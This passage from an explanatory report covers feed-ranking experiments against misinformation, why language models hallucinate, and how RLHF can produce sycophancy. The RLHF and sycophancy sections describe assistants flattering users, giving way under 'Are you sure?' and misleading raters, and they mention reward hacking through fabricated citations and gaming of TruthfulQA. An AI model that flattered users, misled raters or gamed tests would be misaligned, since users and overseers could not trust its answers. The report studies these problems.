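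Although readers found plain engagement ranking's posts the least civil and most emotional, it easily beat the intelligence-based rule in the last row. The University of Copenhagen press release *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* states that the intelligence-based rule improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking, but this is true only of the comparison with personalised engagement ranking. The two engagement rules differ both in whose votes they count and in whether they count downvotes, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

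The 10,000 groups are also weaker evidence than they appear, because all the groups in a condition come from the same 200 or so people. Everyone who got the plain engagement rule read the same nine posts on the three forecasts, so one persuasive post could change the result. Two of the three events didn't happen, so a feed that made people more doubtful about everything would have scored well on most of the test. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* reports that the effects varied widely by topic and that neither alternative was better in every situation.

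### Adding reliable news to real feeds

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers chose three of the algorithms through a competition. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that either kept the platform's own ranking or applied one of the five algorithms.

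*Add News* is the closest to an accuracy intervention. It inserted posts from 95 outlets that NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, another rating company, both judged highly reliable. Half came from moderate outlets and a quarter each from left- and right-leaning ones. The algorithm matched the posts to subjects the person already read about. Inserted posts made up at most 15% of a person's daily total.

The other four were designed to reduce hostility between political camps. *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and a variant also moved down insults and outrage. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that went against expectations about each party, such as a conservative's praise for a Democrat. *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would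 value.

| Algorithm | Hostility (SD) | News knowledge (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | +0.041 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Same, with toxic posts moved down | −0.042* | −0.028 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.019 | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.019 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.089 | −0.38* | +0.19 |

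SD means standard deviation, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level. Pooled over all five algorithms, hostility fell by 0.027 SD. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These changes amount to roughly 7% to 11% of active time, because people used the sites on their computers for only a few minutes a day. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, says the team doesn't know why the platforms differed.

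News knowledge did not change significantly under any algorithm, including Add News, which was designed to increase it. The estimated effect of Add News was −0.089 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.066 and a 95% range from about −0.22 to +0.04. More than a tiny improvement on this test is therefore unlikely, although a small decline remains possible.

What this result means for reliable news in feeds depends on how much news the extension added and how participants were tested. They spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites with the extension running. If they gave every post equal time, 15% of that is about 75 seconds of added news. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. For the test, participants judged whether five recent political headlines were true. The researchers took the headlines from the top stories on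 Google News and altered some to make them false. In January 2025, for example, participants had to decide whether Mike Johnson had won re-election as speaker of the House of Representatives (he had). Because these were top stories, many people would have learned the answers elsewhere, whatever their feed contained.

A person can also pass this test and still believe in a false cancer cure. Add News put more posts from reliable outlets into the feed but removed no false ones, and nobody asked participants about false claims they had seen there. So the result is evidence against the idea that adding a little reliable news makes people better informed about current events, but we can learn little from it about demoting falsehoods.

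Across the five algorithms, knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who were not Democrats, while Democrats showed no clear change. The researchers had planned to compare the parties, but with many outcomes and several subgroups, some differences will look significant by chance, so this result deserves a follow-up.

### Where an accuracy signal comes from

Publisher ratings like those behind Add News are vulnerable to adversarial Goodhart, since a publisher can earn a good rating with routine stories, or buy a respected outlet and change what it prints. Stray and colleagues required two rating companies to agree, which guards against one rater's errors but excludes small and local outlets that neither company has rated.

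*Fact-checks* avoid these problems but take time, so people can evade them by rewording a claim faster than fact-checkers can check each version. People can also keep to insinuations that are hard to call false. Interest groups can flood fact-checkers with complaints about their opponents. Platforms can also stop using fact-checks. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Meta ended its partnership with outside fact-checkers in the United States in January 2025 and replaced them with notes written by users.

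A politically balanced crowd is cheaper than experts and can judge news sources surprisingly well. In *Fighting Misinformation on Social Media Using Crowdsourced Judgments of News Source Quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. The average ratings, weighted so that Democrats and Republicans counted equally, correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Much of this accuracy came from people's distrust of sites they had never heard of, and the crowd did much worse when the researchers left out raters who didn't know a site. A new but careful outlet would therefore start with a bad score.

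Those participants had no reason to lie, because their answers didn't affect how many people saw each outlet. Once ratings affect ranking, partisans gain by marking down the other side's outlets. A platform can limit this by choosing raters at random, so that organised groups can't volunteer. Balancing by party is a crude safeguard, because a two-party average misses other lines along which people can divide, such as religion or region.

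### Agreement between opponents: Community Notes

In X's Community Notes program, volunteers rate each other's notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) treats this as a leading example of *bridging-based ranking*, which promotes items that normally opposed groups both approve of.

The algorithm doesn't ask raters about their politics. It learns their viewpoints from how they rate notes, using a model that predicts each rating as

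μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is the overall average. The product at the end accounts for approval that comes from shared views, and the remainder is the note's helpfulness. X displays a note when its helpfulness passes a threshold.

Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. All of the left-leaning raters and none of the right-leaning ones find note A helpful, while 70% of each group find note B helpful. A simple vote would favour A by 90% to 70%. The model attributes A's support to the raters' viewpoint and estimates that a rater halfway between the two groups would find A helpful half the time. If we ignore differences in raters' leniency, B leads by 70% to 50%.

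This makes the system harder to game than a simple vote, because a crowd of like-minded accounts mostly raises the viewpoint term. An attacker could still have accounts rate ordinary notes like members of the other side for a while, then use them to supply the missing agreement. Opponents can also refuse to agree, so a correct note may never appear when the facts themselves divide people by party. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), from a non-profit that studies online harms, warns that the need for consensus may leave the system unable to deal with controversial content.

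Notes that do appear have a large effect. The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* reports that, across 237,180 chains of reposts, a note cut the later spread of a misleading post by 61.2% on average. A note also raised the likelihood that the author would delete the post by 94.3%. INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026) describes separate research in which authors often withdrew misleading posts quickly after a public note.

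A note can only reduce later reposts, and most notes arrive after a post has done most of its spreading. ISD found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. If a post has already had 80% of the reposts it would get without a note, cutting the rest by 61.2% removes only about 12% of the total. ISD also found that notes fell behind during fast-moving crises such as Hurricanes Helene and Milton.

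Notes depend partly on the professional fact-checkers they are supposed to replace. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, reports that fact-checks are the third most-used reference in proposed notes worldwide and that notes citing them get published faster. Full Fact has an interest in saying so, but the claim can be checked against X's public data. It suggests that cutting funds for fact-checkers would also slow the publication of notes.

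Since late 2025, AI accounts have also been writing notes, which human volunteers still rate. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* evaluates the first seven months, to March 2026. The institute's announcement, *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform*, says the data cover 423,915 notes by people and 24 active AI accounts. Faster writing could shorten the delay, but notes would still have to wait for enough raters. Good ratings from both sides are also a proxy for accuracy, so a developer who tunes a note-writer to win them may end up with notes that are agreeable but occasionally wrong.

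X has also tried applying the idea to posts. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an algorithm, built on Community Notes, that draws attention to posts liked by people who otherwise disagree. Burton and colleagues' results on bridging in feeds are not encouraging. Their bridging rule reduced disagreement more than personalised engagement did, but less than showing posts at random. They also object in principle to seeking consensus on questions that have a right answer, since people can all agree on something false.

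### Changing what users get for sharing

Likes and reposts reward people for attracting attention, whether or not the post is true. In *Changing the Incentive Structure of Social Media Platforms to Halt the Spread of Misinformation* (2023), Laura Globig, Nora Holtz and Tali Sharot added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated platform. Across six experiments with 951 participants, people distinguished true posts from false ones better with these buttons than with likes and dislikes. When sharing could earn trust or distrust, participants also shared more true posts relative to false ones.

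The ranking formula could include a "trust" click as another predicted action with its own weight, which would be far easier than hiring fact-checkers. But the participants had little at stake, and users on a live platform would probably press "distrust" on true posts they dislike, much as they now attack them in replies. X or Facebook would need to combine the buttons with some political balancing, which would bring back the weaknesses of crowds.

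*Accuracy prompts* remind people to think about truth before they share, without changing any rewards. In *Shifting Attention to Accuracy Can Reduce Misinformation Online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues sent private messages to more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars. The message asked them to judge whether one nonpolitical headline was accurate. Afterwards, these users shared news from sources of higher average quality. Pennycook and Rand later pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 participants in *Accuracy Prompts Are a Replicable and Generalizable Approach for Reducing the Spread of Misinformation* (2022). They found that prompts reduced people's stated intention to share false headlines by about 10% relative to a control group.

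This fits the view of Kleinberg and colleagues that people act on impulse in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection, and the preference for accurate headlines that Stewart and colleagues found in their survey. A 10% reduction is modest, but small changes in sharing can add up along a chain of reposts. The bigger worry is that people will stop noticing a reminder they see every day, and that a prompt can't help someone who believes the false headline.

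### Who decides, and who pays?

Many people object that an accuracy term would make a platform the judge of truth, and a company or government that controlled the signal could indeed bury inconvenient reports along with false ones. Defenders of bridging and intelligence-based ranking reply that their rules rely on users' reactions and need no official verdict on each post. But such rules can track truth only indirectly, which is why notes fail on divisive subjects and why the intelligence-based rule had mixed results. Publishing the signal's sources and letting users switch it off would address more of the objection. Engagement ranking isn't neutral either, because somebody chose its weights.

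Platforms also fear losing users. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of Burton's co-authors, concedes in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release that a better algorithm has little value "if users just leave the platform". The field evidence so far doesn't show people leaving. Time on X rose under four of the five algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested, though not every increase was significant. In a study on the social network Bluesky, a redesigned feed showed people less toxic political content than an engagement ranking did, and they still enjoyed the feed (Northwestern University, *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026).

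Neither study tested a ranking by accuracy, however, and some results were unfavorable. People in the experiment by Stray and colleagues spent less time on Facebook and reported slightly worse experiences overall. The Add News algorithm lowered the user experience score the most, by 0.068 standard deviations. The team suggests that news about political opponents may be unpleasant to read, and notes that it had no chance to refine its algorithms with users before the experiment.

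Revenue is the least tested part of the argument. Stray and colleagues measured minutes and clicks, not advertising income, and changed only individual feeds. They expect wider adoption to strengthen the benefits because creators would adapt to the new ranking, but creators would also adapt to whatever the new score rewards by mistake. According to the University of Copenhagen, Burton and colleagues think regulation may be necessary if platforms see the alternatives as a threat to their business.

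### What European law requires of ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates ranking but doesn't require platforms to rank by accuracy. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what they recommend, and any options users have to change them. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. They must assess the risks their systems pose to elections and public health, among other things, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing the ranking.

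A feed without profiling is often chronological, and on Facebook in 2020 the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the ranked one. The option gives users more control but doesn't necessarily make their feed more accurate. The duty to reduce risks could do more for accuracy, because a regulator can ask how a company's ranking affects the spread of false health claims and whether the company tested an alternative. In January 2026 the European Commission extended its investigation of X to the risks of its recommender system, including X's move to a ranking based on its Grok AI model. Since the law sets no target for accuracy, the Commission has to argue case by case that a platform's measures are inadequate.

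## Why does next-word prediction produce fluent falsehoods?

A feed can only spread falsehoods that somebody has posted, while a language model can also write new ones. A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

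DeepSeek-V3 had been through several stages of training by then, but the tendency to write such answers starts in pretraining, where the objective is to predict the next word.

### What the loss rewards

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a text gives the probability of the whole text:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

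The bar means "given". Pretraining reduces the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average of −log p(w₁ … wₙ) over the training texts. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each word adds its own penalty. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the last word adds 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1.

Suppose the training text completes this sentence with "Canberra" nine times out of ten and "Sydney" once. The table shows the average penalty for the last word if the model divides its probability between the two cities.

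| Probability of "Canberra" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 |

The loss falls as the model's probability for the right answer rises to 0.9. Beyond that the loss increases, because the probability then exceeds the share of writers who gave that answer. The loss contains no term for truth, so it favours the right answer only because most writers give it, as with the year of the Declaration of Independence.

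The best prediction also depends on the context. After "Many tourists wrongly think that the capital of Australia is", it is "Sydney". A good predictor therefore has to learn both the facts and people's mistakes, and which kinds of text contain each. The loss doesn't give more weight to the words that carry the facts, so a badly predicted "the" can add as much to it as a badly predicted city.

### Repeating what people get wrong

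*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for *imitative falsehoods*, which are false answers that are likely in the training text. It distinguishes these from errors caused by poor learning, such as when GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. Nothing in the training text favoured that wrong answer. A better predictor would make fewer such mistakes, but it should repeat more superstitions if those are what people write.

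The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tried the questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without this filter. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. Human judges therefore also rated whether each answer was informative.

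The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250. The gap was wider for answers that were both truthful and informative, which made up 21% of the model's answers and 87% of the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open counterpart to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck.

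The test's design could have produced this pattern, because the researchers removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model got right, which lowers its score relative to smaller GPT-3 models. But GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, and they had not used it to choose questions. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions is unlikely to have caused the pattern. Smaller models also gave vague replies more often, and these count as truthful, but larger models still did worse on a multiple-choice version that did not allow vague replies.

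### What happened to the TruthfulQA result

The finding that larger models are less truthful does not hold in general. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compares successive model sizes within 14 families, including GPT-Neo, Llama and Mistral. Among small models, those with better reasoning scores did worse on TruthfulQA, but among large models they did better. The trend reversed at different sizes in different families. In Phi and Gemma, two families trained on more carefully selected text, the scores rose together at every size tested.

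A possible explanation is that small models learn which words usually go together, while larger ones also learn what kind of text they are continuing. A myth is a likely continuation in a chat about superstitions but an unlikely one in a reference book, and corrections of popular myths are common on the web. Telling these contexts apart lowers a model's loss. Selecting the training text would help more simply, by leaving fewer myths to copy.

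Scores have also risen among commercial models. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) introduced a version with two possible answers per question. They judged that the best model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level, though they had no human score for that version. Commercial models have also been through post-training, so their results don't show what pretraining alone would do.

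Some of the improvement may not be real. Evans and colleagues made the new version because the old multiple-choice questions could inflate scores. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old questions using only the answers. The two-answer version has a similar weakness. *Judging by the Cover* reports that a statistical model can tell its true answers from its false ones using six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. The questions have also been public since 2021. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that training a model partly on TruthfulQA's own questions raised its score by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for training on other data.

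Imitation of human error is therefore a real effect of next-word prediction, but not one that must get worse as models grow.

### Errors from error-free text

There is no popular misconception about Kalai's birthday, so imitation can't explain the three wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

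A model that only writes "I don't know" never makes errors, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from true training text. But both have a high cross-entropy loss on new text like the training text. To explain why next-word prediction produces falsehoods, we therefore have to show that a model with a low loss on such text will write them.

It does so by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half of the items are true texts, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training data, and half are plausible false texts, drawn at random. The task is to decide whether each text is valid. A language model can serve as the judge. Let E be the number of possible false texts and V the number of valid ones. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/E, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

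error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a false text. The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the model gets wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often texts above the 1/E threshold occur in the training source and how often they occur in the model's output.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. Each false text makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the judge wrongly accepts one, the model writes that text with a probability above 1/E, more than twice its share of the test. If the judge wrongly rejects true texts that make up 10% of the test, those texts make up 20% of the training source, because only half of the test consists of true texts. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Nearly all of that 20% must be false, because there are only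 V true texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E.

A single birthday shows the bound at work. Suppose the model has never read when a certain woman was born, and consider only the 365 statements that give her a birthday. One is true and 364 are false. The model has no reason to prefer any date, so each gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge rejects them all. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the true half, so its misclassification rate is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero and the bound is

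2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 = 99.7%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

### Why training leads to calibration

The bound constrains a model only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of *miscalibration*. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. A small δ is a weaker requirement, because δ compares the totals at only one threshold. Even a model that gives every text the same probability meets this requirement.

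Minimising the cross-entropy loss tends to make δ small. One possible adjustment to the model multiplies the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is the model's share of output above the threshold minus the training source's share. If 80% of the source lies above the threshold but only 70% of the output does, the slope is −0.1, so a slightly larger s would reduce the loss. At a minimum, no such improvement remains, so δ is zero. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, states that any local optimum of the loss is calibrated in this sense. The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

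There is some evidence that real models behave this way. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues extend a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to estimate how many errors to expect. The result concerns *arbitrary facts*, which follow no pattern and can't be worked out from other facts. Birthdays are the standard example.

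Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about people whose birthdays appear several times, and 200 are about people whose birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary. The *singleton rate* is then 20%. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also an estimate of how often the next statement from the same source would concern somebody new. A calibrated model writes about new people at roughly the same rate. Even if it remembers all 1,000 statements perfectly, it can only guess the new birthdays, so its error rate is about

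0.20 × 364/365 = 19.9%

The errors in this example concern people who do not appear in the training text. The model may well reproduce the birthdays that appear there once, but these singletons matter because they show how much the text leaves out.

The theorem itself has correction terms. With a singleton rate of s, N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, it guarantees with at least 99% probability that

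error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 0.20, N is 10 million and δ is zero, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.042, or about 15%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that memorises the facts it has seen, abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise guesses at random. With 10 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.4%, so the lower bound can't be raised much.

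Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. If half of the questions about obscure people in that text are answered "I don't know", a calibrated model learns to abstain on half of such questions and guess on the rest.

The theory also explains why the falsehoods are fluent. Almost every sentence in the training data shows how grammar, spelling and tone work, but perhaps only one gives a particular person's birthday. The model can therefore produce a natural sentence containing a false date. Country capitals appear so often that the singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

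The singleton rate can't predict invented references to books and articles, which have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Most publications appear in many places, including their authors' web pages and other papers' bibliographies, so the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues reasonably point out that the singleton rate gives only a lower bound on errors, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

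Poor representation causes other errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. Models read text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't see the letters directly. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D.

### How one error leads to another

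A model that writes one word at a time must continue from what it has already written. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when the first word is wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4 and the then-current version of ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities.

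ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. A model can do only limited computation before each word, too little to test a large number for factors, so this first word was often a guess. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17% correctly. Both models gave a justification for every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685).

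Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about each false claim alone in a new conversation, for example whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain those claims. In ordinary text, the most likely continuation after "No" is a reason for saying no, such as a set of factors. The loss rewards this coherence because people rarely write an answer and then argue against it.

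The percentages may be somewhat too high. The right answer to the decisive follow-up question was always "no", so a model that tended to say "no" would have seemed to recognise its mistakes. But GPT-4 gave many wrong "yes" answers about flights and senators, which suggests that it had no general tendency to say "no".

When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models no longer had to answer in the first word. They got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime number questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, an early mistake in the reasoning still led to claims that GPT-4 could recognize as false when they were presented separately. Many newer models, such as DeepSeek-R1, reason before they answer by default, so the 2023 error rates are out of date. The mechanism still applies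 to long texts, where an invented detail in the first paragraph becomes part of the context for the rest.

Snowballing depends on writing word by word, but Kalai and colleagues' theorem holds for any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text, including one that produces whole documents at once.

### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that have had no further training. As a counterexample, they describe a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, and its δ is large, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

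Pretraining won't produce a model that abstains when it doesn't know the answer, because the loss penalises abstention wherever a writer would have given an answer. Suppose new text states the birthday of someone the model has never read about. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, the date adds 5.9 nats to the loss. If it assigns 99% to "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% over the dates, the date adds 10.5 nats. Later training or the surrounding software has to make abstention worthwhile, and developers who grade only for right answers miss the chance to do this in training.

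To abstain at the right moments, a system needs some sign of when it is likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Looking facts up also reduces hallucination considerably, but it doesn't help with tasks like counting letters, and when a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or say that it doesn't know.

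Xu and colleagues tried to prove in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable for any language model, by showing that no computable model can agree with every computable version of the truth on all inputs. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) disputes their interpretation, despite its title. The proof counts every kind of error as a hallucination, and it needs infinitely many inputs, although real inputs have a limited length. A model could also answer "I don't know", which differs from the truth but isn't a false claim. The same paper discusses Suzuki and colleagues, who argue that the unavoidable errors can be rare enough to be statistically negligible.

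The database program avoids hallucination because it answers so little. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system that abstains on every input trivially avoids hallucination, so the interesting limit is on how much a system can answer without error.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model in Kalai and Vempala's original framework can't avoid hallucination simply by being miscalibrated. Whether it hallucinates depends on "innovation", the probability that it produces statements that were not in its training data. Regardless of the amount of training data, a model that innovates will almost certainly produce some falsehoods, and one that doesn't innovate will produce none.

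The conclusion depends on the assumption that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. This is a strong assumption, which Das and Srivastava take from Kalai and Vempala, and it ignores what a model can infer. If the training data includes a woman's birth year, 1980, a model can infer that she turned 20 in 2000, even if the data doesn't include that statement. It is far more likely to be true than a statement that she turned 50 that year. The framework also has no independent notion of truth, because it counts anything the source of the data could have produced as a fact. This is reasonable for birthdays, but it fits arithmetic and geography poorly.

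### What the argument leaves open

Some of the newer theorem's assumptions make its bound cautious, because real training text contains errors and can state the same fact in many wordings, both of which should raise the error rate. The theorem also assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. Someone who asks mainly about celebrities will see fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests, and a genealogist will see more. Many facts are also less arbitrary than birthdays. For example, a person's name often hints at their nationality, so a model can do better than chance when guessing the nationality of someone it has never read about.

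The framework also treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

Some critics blame the architecture of language models rather than the incentives that Kalai and colleagues emphasize. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) describes the models as "coherence engines", built to produce plausible text with no structural means of tying a claim to evidence. On this view, better incentives won't be enough. The two accounts overlap more than the critics suggest, since Kalai and colleagues themselves attribute invented references to the network's poor storage of titles, which is a fault of the model and not of its incentives. But the theorem covers any architecture, so replacing the present one wouldn't by itself prevent errors on arbitrary facts.

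A model may invent an answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because its training rewarded it for not abstaining. Kalai and colleagues name both causes, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) criticizes their analysis for not separating them empirically. The newer study tries to do so by comparing requests about real but obscure works with requests that have no correct answer. The model has about equally little information in both cases, but the honest answer differs.

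The distinction matters because developers can address missing facts with better data or a search tool, but they need to change the reward if it encourages guessing. The *Nature* paper has four authors, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting hallucination as a problem of incentives that the whole field shares. This doesn't affect the proofs, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to want independent evidence on how much of the hallucination in deployed models comes from each cause.

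## What happens to accuracy when a model is trained on approval or engagement?

Pretraining rewards a language model for writing what people would have written. Post-training can reward it for answers people approve of, which lets raters mark down a popular myth or a made-up birthday. But approval is also only a proxy for accuracy, because it depends on what raters know and notice, and partly on what they would like to hear.

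### From comparisons to a reward

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). For each prompt, a person picks the better of two answers, and thousands of such choices train the reward model, which gives any answer a number r. The usual loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here the logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into the predicted chance that a rater will choose the first answer. If the chosen answer has a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the predicted chance is 69% and the loss is 0.37. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the rewards towards the opposite order.

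Suppose a user asks about a medicine and mentions a mistaken belief about it, and raters compare an answer that goes along with the belief to one that corrects it. If 60% of raters choose the agreeable answer, the reward model's average loss is lowest when that answer's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The facts about the medicine affect the rewards only through the raters' choices.

If 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, a language model trained only to raise the reward learned from their ratings would give that answer every time. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting version and makes this shift smaller. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification mathematically and proposes a change to training that prevents it. It also warns that the evidence from real models is mostly observational and often can't show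 whether the reward or the optimisation method is responsible.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and the reward that stands in for that person's rating during training. The experiments by Gao and colleagues simulated the gap between the reward and the ratings. Wen and colleagues cite research on the gap between the ratings and correctness, in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

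### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants' feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution was more positive if the user claimed to like it and more negative if the user claimed to dislike it. When the researchers asked "Are you sure?" after correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

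Even when the user suggested a wrong answer only hesitantly, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. In another test, the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the wrong name even though they could identify the real poet when asked directly, so lack of knowledge can't explain these errors.

Developers have since replaced all five assistants, but Sharma and colleagues' attempt to explain their behaviour remains useful. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from preference data published by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted which answer the rater had chosen in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

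Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether a rater chose it. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimising answers against Claude 2's reward model made some forms of sycophancy more common and others less common. When they gave the reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, best-of-n sampling produced more truthful answers than it did with the ordinary scores. This suggests the reward model could detect truthful answers better than its ordinary scores indicated.

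### How much pressure do the ratings exert?

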